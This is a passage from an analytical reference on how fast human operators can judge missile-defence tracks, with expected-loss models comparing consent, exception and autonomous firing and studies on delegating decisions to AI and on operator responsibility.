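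### What experts attend to

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, addresses why an operator calls one track a missile and another an airliner, which timing models don't explain. In *Modeling and Analysis of a Dynamic Judgment Task Using a Lens Model Approach*, Ann Bisantz and colleagues (2000) applied it to people identifying aircraft in a simulated naval air-defence task.

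The analyst records many tracks, with the cues that were available for each one, such as speed, altitude and the friend-or-foe reply. The analyst then fits two equations. One predicts what each track really was from the cues, and the other predicts what the operator called it from the same cues. Comparing them shows whether the operator gives each cue the importance it deserves. In its simplest form, the result is:

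*r = G × E × S*

Here *r* is the correlation between the operator's judgements and the truth. *E* is how well the cues predict the truth, *G* is how closely the operator's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and *S* is how consistently the operator applies their own weighting.

If *E* is 0.9, *G* is 0.95 and *S* is 0.9, the operator's judgements have a correlation of 0.77 with the truth. If haste makes the operator erratic and *S* falls to 0.6, the correlation drops to 0.51, although the operator knows as much as before. Teaching this operator which cues matter would do little, but practice against the clock or a display that combines the cues might help more. If *E* were low instead, neither training nor such a display would help much, and the crew would need better sensors.

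The model does not include time, so an analyst would have to fit it separately to judgements made in, say, 30, 10 and 5 seconds to see which cues the operator stops using. If altitude drops out of the equation at 10 seconds, designers can use that finding to decide what to put on the main screen.

The lens model's usual linear equations suit people who add up evidence, but they work less well when one cue overrides the rest, as the F-14 code did on Vincennes. The analyst also has to know which cues the operator really had. Vincennes' computer recorded the airliner climbing, but the captain was told it was descending, so an equation fitted to the recorded altitude would have misrepresented his reasoning. Operators may also use cues without knowing it. If Klein is right, the officer on HMS Gloucester who identified the Silkworm was unknowingly responding to how far from the coast the track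 first appeared, and he would have left that out if an analyst had asked him to list his cues. The full lens equation has an extra term for agreement that the listed cues don't explain, which can show that something is missing but can't identify it.

### Learning from experts' choices

Machine learning offers a way to model experienced operators without asking them to explain their thinking. The 2021 essay that called for models of experienced crews at near-zero cycle times proposed inferring the crews' thinking from their choices. Cowen and Williams planned a testbed for strike planning in which a computer generates plans for hitting a target, an expert picks the better of two, and the process repeats with further plans.

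The testbed would record each choice with the expert's reasons and the state of the scenario, including the threats, the available weapons, the sources used to locate the target and the layout of the display. In some scenarios, satellite navigation would be unavailable or cloud would hide the target. A learning program would look for patterns in the choices and use them to train a planning aid. Experts would judge the retrained aid's next plans, and the cycle would repeat.

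Experts have little time to spare, so the proposal relies on active learning, in which the program asks only about the cases that would teach it most. With 20 plans there are 190 possible pairs, and an expert who took a minute over each would need more than three hours. The essay gives no formula for choosing among them, but a common approach assigns each plan a score *u* and sets the chance that the expert prefers plan A to plan B at:

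*P = 1/(1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))*

If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the expert is expected to pick A about 73% of the time. When the program gives one option in a pair a 95% chance of being picked, the expert's choice will probably add little information. A pair rated at 50–50 provides more than three times as much information on average, so the program presents that pair to the expert instead.

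Cowen and Williams don't appear to have published any results since. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) similarly argues for software that learns from its users, because commanders will have less and less time to make decisions. It too is a proposal, and much of it is about gaps in existing methods.

The testbed has a weakness as a model of experts in a hurry. The naval officers Klein described rarely compared options, but experts using the testbed must compare them every time. It might learn which plan an expert prefers after thinking about it but predict poorly what the same person would do with 5 seconds left. It also learns about planning a strike, where the expert can usually wait for a better plan. To model response times, researchers would have to add deadlines and record how long each choice took, and the proposal includes neither.

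### Would people delegate to a copy of an expert?

If software can learn an expert's preferences, an armed force might let it make decisions that nobody has time to make. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is testing part of this idea. According to *In the Moment*, DARPA's programme of the same name investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to software aligned with an individual person, and concentrates on decisions over which experts disagree. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the first application as battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

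The researchers first give a person a set of dilemmas and score the answers on a few attributes. One is merit focus, the extent to which the person prioritises patients who weren't to blame for what happened. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the company, a contractor on the programme, then matches software to that person. A language model rates how strongly each possible action expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic selects the action closest to the person's scores. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for comparing such decision-makers, gives the example of an injured thief whose wounds are worse than another patient's. The unaligned software treats the thief first for that reason, but a version matched to someone with a strong merit focus might treat the other patient first.

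The latest available results are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The study had 64 participants, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Each participant saw decisions by software matched to them, by unmatched software and by software chosen to disagree with them. When they had to delegate to either the matched or the unmatched software, they chose the matched software 85% of the time.

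The link between how closely the software matched a participant and how much that participant trusted it was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, so matching accounted for only around 5% of the variation in trust. McVay and colleagues also put people through a less scripted emergency in virtual reality, and found that the attribute scores predicted the order in which people treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is encouraging for models built from desk-based questions, because it suggests that some preferences carry over to a more realistic setting.

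The 85% figure is weaker evidence of willingness to delegate, because participants had to choose one of the two programs and couldn't keep the decision for themselves. Kitware's own descriptions of the programme's target mix preference between programs with willingness to delegate. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the aim as raising the preference for matched over baseline software from 60% to 85%, which McVay and colleagues' participants reached. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%, a much bolder goal that a forced choice can't test.

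Britain ran its own trial with the same methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, reports that participants judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, though an air-defence operator will always know that the system is a machine. Dstl had published no findings when it described the trial in March 2026.

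Only some decisions in missile defence resemble triage. A commander who has interceptors to protect either a port or an airfield, but not both, must choose according to priorities, and might reasonably want software that applies the same ones. But whether a track is an airliner is a question of fact. Software matched to the officers of USS Vincennes would have repeated their mistake of identifying an airliner as hostile, and they might have trusted it more because its answer matched their own.

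### Fitting in minutes, predicting in seconds

The difficulty with all these models is that analysts fit them to situations where people have time to respond, then apply them where people don't. In the table of response-time curves, the lognormal with a σ of 0.5 and the original nuclear model differ by only 2 percentage points in windows of 30, 13 and 8 seconds. At 5 seconds, the lognormal gives the operator an 8% chance of responding in time and the nuclear model gives none. Data from the longer windows would hardly show which model was right at 5 seconds.

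People speed up as a deadline approaches, as the luggage searchers and the drivers did, so more data from long windows wouldn't be enough to predict responses in short ones. A curve fitted to unhurried answers will tend to underestimate how many operators answer in a short window. An analyst who also assumes the accuracy of unhurried decisions will tend to overestimate the quality of those answers, because people skip checks when they rush.

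Nuclear analysts have some protection against this error. The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), written by the American power industry's research institute (EPRI) and the US nuclear regulator (NRC), include sufficient time among the checks for whether an action is feasible at all. An action with a 10-second median and a 5-second window would be hard to justify as feasible. Missile defenders can't simply set such an action aside, because the system must do something in those 5 seconds even if the operator doesn't.

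Real attacks are too few to correct the models. If operators had responded in time in all of 14 separate attacks, their true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim that they respond in time in 99% of attacks would take about 300 attacks without a failure. The 14 missiles fired at Al Udeid don't count as 14 separate tests, because they came in one attack that the crews expected.

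Simulators can supply the numbers, but their realism is again a problem. The 1990 nuclear study questioned how analysts estimate the median response time, partly because operators said they would behave differently in the plant. Those operators knew the simulated installation well, whereas an air-defence simulator also has to imitate an enemy weapon whose radar signature and manoeuvres may be secret or unknown.

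### What an experiment would have to measure

Researchers could test the extrapolation by giving trained crews response windows ranging from about a minute down to 2 seconds, in random order, and fitting their models using only the windows of 15 seconds or more. They would publish each model's predictions for 8, 5 and 2 seconds before looking at the results for those windows. A model that predicted those results poorly would be of little use for deciding how to automate a real battery, even if it fitted the longer windows well.

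The tracks should include ballistic missiles, gliders that turn late, airliners, and friendly jets with broken transponders. Researchers would also need to vary the number of tracks, whether the system fires or holds if the operator doesn't respond, and whether the machine's advice is right. Some crews should face an attack after hours without activity, since volunteers who know that the next track will be hostile are unlikely to behave like people at the end of a night watch.

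For each track, the researchers would record when the operator first looked at it, when the operator identified it, what action the operator took and whether that action was correct. A missed deadline should count as a separate result. After the deadline, the operator could still say what they would have decided. That would separate operators who were about to make the right decision from those who did not know what to do, and the two groups need different help.

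The researchers would need about 300 independent trials at that window alone to estimate an 8% chance of an answer to within 3 percentage points. Thirty operators doing ten trials each would give a less precise estimate, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Experienced crews are scarce, so the study would probably have to recruit from several units and use most of the trials on the short windows.

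The US Air Force already runs experiments with suitable participants. Its DASH experiments bring together battle managers and software developers, and the latest one collected data on participants' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The tasks concern command and planning, so the results can't substitute for data on missile defence, but similar experiments could include engagements with deadlines.

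An earlier American planning experiment shows why the choice of participants matters. Diena.lt's *Ar dirbtinis intelektas gali pakeisti generolus?* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce solutions, 48% of which assessors judged acceptable, while AI worked 97% faster and 90% of its solutions were acceptable. But some of the people were working outside their specialty, and the youngest had two years of training and no experience with the electronic warfare systems involved. All of them also had to absorb a 20-page briefing at short notice. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the most experienced crews, though a fair one of newcomers under pressure.

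## When does an operator's decision improve the outcome?

Waiting for an operator who answers in time in only a third of attacks may still improve the outcome. Whether it does depends on what the system does in the other two thirds, how often the operator is right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Engineers often compare such arrangements by expected loss, which is the severity of each kind of mistake multiplied by its probability, added up over all the kinds. The arrangement with the lowest expected loss does best on average.

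Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this method to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. Their criterion uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and the probability of a failure.

The probability that a track is hostile can determine whether an operator or a machine does better, as an invented example shows. The machine misses 2% of hostile tracks and fires at 10% of harmless ones. The operator misses 10% and fires at 4%. A missed attack counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful engagement as a loss of 5. If half of all tracks are hostile, the average loss per track is 0.26 for the machine and 0.15 for the operator, so the operator does better. If 95% are hostile and the error rates stay the same, the machine does better, with an average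 loss of 0.044 against the operator's 0.105.

At a missile battery, the operator and the machine work in sequence, and the operator may run out of time. This comparison instead treats them as alternatives.

### Who should decide on the runway?

Airline pilots face an even shorter deadline when an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating for take-off. They must stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. At V1 or above, they must take off and then make an emergency landing. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), pilots have 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to close the throttles.

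Inagaki modelled this decision mathematically, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who hesitate or misread the situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for example, can produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine. He calculated the expected loss after an alert and concluded that the pilot should have the final say far below V1, but that the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

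This result conflicts with human-centred automation, a widely held design principle under which a person must always keep final authority. When Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested better displays, the displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as switching authority between pilot and computer did. A defender of the principle could argue for better displays because pilots have to interpret the usual "Engine failure" message, which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki agrees that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display helped them directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort".

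A person or a machine also has to decide when to hand control to the automation. Inagaki describes experiments in which people who had to turn on automation themselves seemed to benefit less from it when their workload rose abruptly. Tired people were less likely to turn it on. An operator in the middle of a large attack may therefore be the wrong person to make that decision.

Inagaki shows that a machine should sometimes have final authority, but not that a missile battery is one of those cases. In his argument, the computer takes over from a hesitant pilot only where its expected loss is lower than the pilot's. A battery's computer may misidentify the track, and deciding faster would not correct that mistake.

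### Consent, exception and full autonomy

The following model is this reference's own. It adds a deadline to the expected-loss comparison. A computer has flagged a track as a missile, and the track really is hostile with probability *p*. The operator answers in time with probability *q*, which analysts can take from a response-time curve. An operator who answers in time approves a hostile track with probability *a* and rejects a harmless one with probability *r*. A missed attack costs *M* and a wrongful engagement costs *W*. (These two letters no longer stand for machine time and the decision window.)

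Under management by consent, the system misses a hostile track unless the operator approves it in time. It fires at a harmless one only if the operator wrongly approves it in time:

*Loss under consent = pM(1 − qa) + (1 − p)Wq(1 − r)*

Under management by exception, the system misses a hostile track only if the operator wrongly rejects it in time. It fires at a harmless one unless the operator rejects it in time:

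*Loss under exception = pMq(1 − a) + (1 − p)W(1 − qr)*

A fully autonomous system fires at every flagged track and loses (1 − *p*)*W* on average. A system that never fires loses *pM*. Subtracting the loss under exception from the loss under consent gives a simple result:

*Consent − exception = (1 − q)[pM − (1 − p)W]*

The operator's accuracy doesn't affect which default is better, because both arrangements follow the operator's decision if it comes in time. They differ only when the operator doesn't answer, in which case the system holds fire under consent and shoots under exception. Exception is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*M* + *W*), and consent is better when it is smaller.

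As *q* falls to zero, management by exception becomes full autonomy, so a person who is officially on the loop is in practice out of it. Under management by consent, the weapon never fires. This fits the account in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), in which a decision causally depends on a person in the loop but not on a person on the loop.

Suppose that *M* is 1, *W* is 5, *a* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.6. The operator approves nearly all real missiles but also approves 40% of the harmless tracks that the computer has flagged. Let *q* be 0.355, the chance of an answer within 8.3 seconds on the lognormal curve with a median of 10 seconds and a σ of 0.5. All these values are invented. The average losses per flagged track are:

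| Chance that the track is hostile | Never fire | Consent | Exception | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.19 | 1.50 |

At 95%, exception does best, and consent loses three times as much because the system often waits for an answer that doesn't come. At 70%, consent does best, but it is barely better than switching the battery off. Exception and consent do equally well at 83%.

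The figures for Patriot in Iraq in 2003 were nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With those figures, *p* could easily fall on either side of that line, depending on how often the computer mistook a flight for a missile. If it had flagged all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about 69% of the flagged tracks would have been hostile. With one mistake in 100,000 flights, the figure would have been 96%. A tenfold cut in false alarms would therefore change the better default from consent to exception, even if the operators' speed stayed the same. Closing the airspace, as Qatar did before the attack on Al Udeid, can have the same effect without any change to the computer.

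A shorter decision window does not by itself justify automatic fire. At 70%, cutting the window to zero raises the loss from 0.68 to 0.70 under consent and from 1.19 to 1.50 under exception. Switching to automatic fire because operators can no longer keep up would therefore make the outcome much worse at 70%, although it would be the right decision at 95%.

### When is a veto worth having?

Comparing exception with full autonomy shows when the operator's veto does more good than harm. It helps only if:

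*(1 − p)Wr > pM(1 − a)*

The left side is the harm the operator prevents by rejecting harmless tracks, and the right side is the harm the operator causes by rejecting real missiles. Both apply only when the operator answers in time, so *q* changes the size of the veto's net effect but not whether it helps or hurts.

With the same invented values, the veto helps when the chance that a flagged track is hostile is below about 98%. Above that, the operator's rare mistakes about real missiles do more harm than correct vetoes prevent. Requiring approval is better than never firing only when that chance is above 68%, because this operator wrongly approves so many harmless tracks. The operator therefore improves the outcome between 68% and 98%. Consent is the better arrangement up to 83%, and exception is better above that.

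These limits depend heavily on the losses assigned to each mistake. If the missile might carry a nuclear warhead and the loss from a missed attack is set at 100 instead of 1, exception beats consent whenever *p* is above about 5%. The model also assumes that an interceptor always works. If it works half the time, firing prevents only half the loss from an attack, and with the original losses the break-even point rises from 83% to 91%. This matters for gliders because nobody has shown publicly how often current interceptors would hit them.

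### How much of the result does the operator cause?

An operator can hold a decisive post and still have little effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that effect. They distinguish the duties that an organisation gives an operator from the operator's causal responsibility, which is the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. Legal and moral responsibility are separate again. For a weapon that classifies targets itself but lets a person overrule it, they define causal responsibility as:

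*Responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)*

*Z* is whether the weapon engages, and *Y* is the machine's classification. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability of each possible outcome. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about whether the weapon engages that remains once the machine's classification is known. The operator's share is zero if the classification is always enough to predict with certainty whether the weapon engages, and 100% if it doesn't help predict this at all.

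Suppose a machine calls half of all tracks hostile, and the operator reverses its answer 10% of the time in each direction. The uncertainty about whether a track will be engaged is 1 bit before anyone knows the machine's answer and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the operator's share of the uncertainty is 47%. If the operator reverses only 1% of the answers, that share is 8%.

Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideally rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has some independent information. The share depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's, where sensitivity means the ability to tell targets from other objects. In their main example, the operator's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive,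 the operator's share is 40% to 60% when both have high sensitivity and 60% to 80% when both have low sensitivity.

The calculation gives the same share whether the person is in the loop or on it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two isn't always as large as people think. They acknowledge that their model ignores time, which is what separates the two arrangements.

A deadline also reduces the operator's share. Suppose the machine's answer stands unless the operator reverses it in time. If the operator who would reverse 10% of the answers gets to only 35.5% of them before the deadline, only 3.6% of the answers change, and the share falls from 47% to 22%. The share can therefore fall because the machine becomes too fast for the operator to follow, even if it becomes no more accurate.

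A large share isn't necessarily good, however. Operators who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The share measures only how much a person affects the result, so the expected-loss comparison is still needed to determine whether the person improves it.

### People who do too much

People aren't ideally rational, so Douer and Meyer tested their predictions in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of different lengths and judged whether each came from the longer, defective batch or the shorter, sound one. The batches overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. A red or green square showed a machine's classification.

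For half the students the batches overlapped heavily, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half had an easier task and a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with two machines, one at each level of sensitivity. The students' causal shares were:

| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
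| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were fairly good except when students who were poor judges worked with a good machine. These students should have left nearly everything to the machine, but they contributed almost four times as much as the model predicted. Their combined sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to follow its colour. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overrating their own ability.

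A second experiment, with 30 other students, produced a similar measured share, 43%. It also tested a machine that was just as sensitive but set to mark nearly every defective item red, which meant that it also marked 65% of the sound ones red. The model predicted that students would rely on this machine much less and have a share of 73%, but the measured share was 85%.

That second machine resembles an air-defence computer set to let no missile through. An operator can contribute more alongside such a machine, because many of its alarms are false. But the students put far too little weight on its green signals, even though 99% of the items it marked green were sound.

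The participants were students judging rectangles, with up to 30 seconds for each one and no lives at stake, so the results don't show what the share would be for a Patriot crew. But they do show that people can interfere too much as well as too little. The Patriot losses of 2003 happened because crews trusted the computer too readily, but training crews only to question it more could lead them to interfere too much.

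### Hurried and shared mistakes

The expected-loss model treats the operator's accuracy as fixed, but people make more mistakes when they hurry. Suppose that in a short window *a* falls from 0.95 to 0.8 and *r* from 0.6 to 0.3. The range in which the operator improves the outcome then shrinks from 68–98% to 81–88%. If the operator is so rushed that they are only guessing, both limits meet at 83% and the range disappears.

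Pressing the operator to answer faster can therefore increase the loss. When 95% of flagged tracks are hostile, the careful operator, who answers in time in 35.5% of cases, brings the loss under exception to 0.21. A hurried operator with the lower accuracy, who answers in time in 80% of cases, raises it to 0.34, which is worse than full autonomy.

This is a good reason not to use accuracy figures from unhurried tests, but it doesn't undermine the comparison. Researchers can measure *a* and *r* at each deadline and put the results into the formulas.

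The operator and the computer may also make the same mistake, because both often rely on the same radar and the operator usually sees the computer's label before forming an opinion. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, note that people feel strong pressure to believe an early-warning system that reports an attack. They suggest assuming that people who hand over part of a task have handed over all of it.

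The model can take this into account only if *r* is the chance that the operator rejects a harmless track that the computer has already misclassified as a missile. An operator might reject 90% of harmless tracks in an ordinary test but only 20% of those the computer has misclassified. With *r* at 0.2, *a* at 0.95 and 95% of flagged tracks hostile, the veto improves the result by less than 0.001. Test designers would need to collect the computer's worst mistakes and show those to operators, because testing with average traffic would make the veto look far more useful than it is.

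Douer and Meyer's calculation of the operator's contribution also assumes that the operator and the machine have independent information. Where both depend on one radar, the operator probably contributes less than they calculate.

### What if nobody knows the odds?

In a crisis, commanders may have little idea of *p*, the fraction of flagged tracks that is hostile. Those who expect an attack, as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg did, may also be too sure that *p* is high.

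To choose a default with the invented costs, the commander needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 83%, not its exact value. If *p* could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, the commander can compare how much each wrong choice would add to the average loss. Choosing exception when *p* is 70% adds 0.52, and choosing consent when it is 95% adds 0.45. A commander who wanted to limit the worst mistake would narrowly prefer consent. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and one would be useful here.

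More time helps even if the odds remain unknown. If the operator could answer in time in 90% of cases, those penalties would fall to 0.08 and 0.07, and the choice of default would matter much less. Extra seconds from earlier tracking are therefore most valuable to a force that doesn't know how reliable its computer's alarms are.

The relative harm of each kind of error is also uncertain, and more data won't settle it. Someone has to judge how many missed attacks are as bad as shooting down an airliner. A force makes this judgement when it chooses a default, even if it never says so openly.

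### Is responsibility a cost?

Some people would reject the whole calculation because they believe that when a weapon kills someone wrongly, a person must have made the decision and be answerable for it, however many missiles are intercepted. Entering a wrongful killing as a loss of 5 treats it as acceptable if the benefit is large enough. Douer and Meyer describe related fears of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is rightly responsible for what an automated weapon does, and note that such concerns have led to calls for restrictions or a ban.

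One reply is that the calculation can respect a moral or legal limit without assigning it a numerical value. If automatic fire is wrong in principle, a force can rule out exception and full autonomy first, then compare the remaining options. It can still calculate how much loss the limit adds. In the example where 95% of flagged tracks are hostile, requiring consent raises the average loss from 0.21 to 0.67, and most of the increase falls on people in the undefended port. They have moral claims too, so refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the conflict between their lives and those of people in a misidentified aircraft.

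This reply leaves open whether a machine may ever decide to kill, because expected loss can't show that. Someone who thinks a machine must never make that decision has no reason to change their mind just because the machine does better on average. The formulas also don't cover what the law requires of the person in charge.

But the objection also counts against keeping a person at the console for the sake of appearances. With a *q* of 0.355 under exception, in nearly two thirds of cases the system fires before anyone has decided about that track. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator in this position may face unjustified legal liability and self-blame for something they barely influenced. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails. Real human responsibility therefore depends on how often the operator answers in time and how often the answer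 changes the result.

*Don't blame me* (2026) found that the number of actions open to people overseeing an automated system significantly affected how morally responsible they felt, and also affected how accurately and quickly they decided. By changing the actions available to operators, designers may therefore change both the outcome and who feels responsible for it.

A sound decision can still end badly. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example in which a machine raises an alarm that makes a real threat 72% likely. The person's own evidence points strongly the other way and lowers the probability to 8%. Rejecting the alarm is reasonable, although the person will be wrong 8% of the time. If a force punished every operator who rejected an alarm about a real missile on such evidence, others would learn to approve whatever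 the computer flagged, and the veto would no longer protect anyone from the computer's mistakes.

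## Where can human judgement go when the moment of firing is too short?

An operator with 5 seconds to judge a track may have had hours beforehand to think about what kinds of track could appear. Armed forces can use those hours to decide when a weapon may fire, how much it should do by itself and what should make it stop. They can also shorten the earlier steps with machine advice and train the operator to spot the machine's mistakes. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from students and planning exercises. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against manoeuvring hypersonic weapons.

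### Setting the rules before an attack

Air-defence commanders already make part of the decision in advance when they set a weapon control status. Under "weapons hold", a battery fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at targets that the crew has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything that the crew has not identified as friendly, which puts a friendly jet with a broken transponder in much more danger. Local commanders can usually impose a stricter status than the one they receive, but not a looser one. Commanders can also set up engagement zones, which assign a defined block of airspace to one kind of weapon. Friendly aircraft avoid that block or cross it by agreed routes.

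The U.S. Navy's *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a training text, shows how this authority is divided among officers at sea. In its example, a guided-missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off the coast of an invented country. The commander of the battle group has set the warning status to yellow, meaning hostilities are probable. When an alarm sounds at 2 a.m., the captain is absent and the tactical action officer is responsible for the ship's weapons.

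The crew should set up the combat system's automatic reactions before the moment of firing. Crews enter these rules by hand, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' combat-system manuals. It requires the manuals to explain what the system can and can't do in its manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, which helps crews write sensible rules. The group commander therefore judges how likely an attack is, the ship's crew chooses what the computer may do about one, and the officer on watch supervises. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, the Navy's principle of centralized planning and decentralized execution lets commanders react when time is extremely short.

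No public rule appears to fix how long these settings may last. An Aegis crew switches a doctrine on and can halt the engagements it starts, so the crew can also withdraw its permission. But someone has to notice that conditions have changed. If a commander enables automatic fire because there are no aircraft within 150 kilometres, that may no longer be true 10 minutes later, since an airliner at 900 kilometres per hour covers that distance in that time. An automatic mode that expired after 10 minutes unless renewed would make the commander check again, but it could also expire during an attack.

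Rules for automatic fire can be narrower for hypersonic weapons than for most other threats. Suppose a battery fires automatically only at objects heading for the port at more than 1 kilometre per second. Airliners fly at about a quarter of that speed, and fighters rarely reach 0.7 kilometres per second, so the rule excludes both. It also excludes subsonic cruise missiles and any glider that has slowed below the threshold, so the crew would need other rules for those. The protection for aircraft still depends on the computer measuring speed correctly.

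### Signing for a decision in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more formal way to decide beforehand, an "advance control directive" for weapons that act when their commander can't follow what is happening or intervene. It resembles the advance care directive that some patients sign, which tells doctors what treatment to give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide.

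A team including the commander, lawyers, simulation experts and technical specialists would run the weapon through simulated attacks, slowed down enough for people to work through each decision. The commander would then sign a document stating which missions the weapon may carry out, in what conditions, and with what goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for each function and what records the weapon must keep for later review. More senior commanders would need to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for using the weapon. The signature would carry less moral weight if the commander had received partial or misleading information, just as a patient's consent does when the patient has been poorly informed.

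The main objection also comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that care directives often have little bearing on the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. War is at least as hard to foresee. Even a simple directive may have to cover many cases. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civil aircraft are nearby and whether the friend-or-foe equipment works, produce 32 combinations. Ten produce 1,024, and a team that spent 10 minutes on each would need about 170 hours.

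Devitt replies that people can restrict a weapon to the functions they have planned for. This reply fits missile defence better than most uses of force, because a battery protects a known place and has few actions to choose from. But the directive would still need a default for cases that nobody foresaw, and someone would have to choose whether that default was to fire or hold fire. An enemy who learned the rules could also design an attack that fell outside them. Devitt presents a method for writing such directives but does not test whether they work.

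### Changing modes with the situation

A rule that suits a quiet night may be too strict during an attack, but keeping a looser rule in place when airliners are flying may be dangerous. Cowen and Williams therefore propose variable autonomy, in which the machine's share of the work changes with the circumstances.

The expected-loss model suggests that the switch between management by consent and management by exception should depend on the share of flagged tracks that are hostile. With the model's invented loss values, exception was better than consent when that share was above 83%. Suppose it is 69% on an ordinary day, so the battery waits for approval. Satellites then detect missile launches, and hostile tracks become ten times as common relative to harmless ones. The hostile share rises to 96%, and the battery should switch to exception. If airliners then divert through the area and harmless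 flagged tracks become five times as common, the share falls to 82%, and the battery should switch back.

A person or a computer has to trigger each change. On the cruiser, the captain or tactical action officer could enable the automatic mode when the group commander issues a new warning status. The experiments that Inagaki described suggest that leaving the change to a busy operator is risky. A computer could switch faster, for example when two independent sensors report the same launch. But a commander would have to give it permission in advance, and a false report could then start automatic fire.

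Satellite tracking could give the hypothetical battery 175 seconds of extra warning, which might be enough for a commander to order the change of mode and confirm that the crew had made it. If the battery's own radar first found the missile at 100 kilometres, the operator would have only 5 seconds, which would be too short to change modes.

If the hostile share hovered around 83%, the mode could change so often that the crew lost track of whether silence meant "fire" or "hold fire". Commanders could reduce the switching by using two thresholds, moving to exception at 90% and back to consent at 75%, but the battery would sometimes stay longer in the less suitable mode. In the example, it would remain in exception after the airliners arrived.

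### Warning the operator before the automation fails

A crew can adjust the automation sensibly only if they know when it is becoming unreliable. Cowen and Williams call automation "brittle" if it compensates for a growing problem until it fails without warning. Their example is an uncrewed boat that has to hold its position to launch a weapon. When the current strengthens or seaweed fouls the propeller, the automation adds engine power and the boat stays in place. The operator may see nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit.

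Their alternative is graceful degradation. The display shows that the automation is compensating and how fast the problem is growing, and the system does less by itself as it approaches its limits. Suppose the boat's engine is at 60% of full power and needs another 10 percentage points every hour. An operator who sees this trend has four hours to respond, but an alarm that sounds only at full power leaves no time.

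On a missile battery, this could help with faults that build up over minutes or hours, such as a failing data link. It might have helped on USS Gettysburg, where the watch team didn't know the friend-or-foe system wasn't working. It would do less for a glider that turns sharply, because the prediction of its target can become useless within seconds. Reducing the automation at that moment would also give the operator a decision they have no time to make.

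Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a simple warning about unreliable advice. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. A program recommended one, and it was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw how confident the program was in each recommendation. The program was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident.

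The students used this information, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the program was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted fewer of the right recommendations when it was less confident, 87% instead of 91%, and took longer to decide.

These figures imply that the students were right about 82% of the time when the program was somewhat confident, much better than the 60% they would have scored by always agreeing with it. When it was highly confident, they were right about 88% of the time, slightly worse than the 90% from always agreeing. If trained crews behaved the same way, a force could reserve the operator's time for the less certain tracks without losing accuracy.

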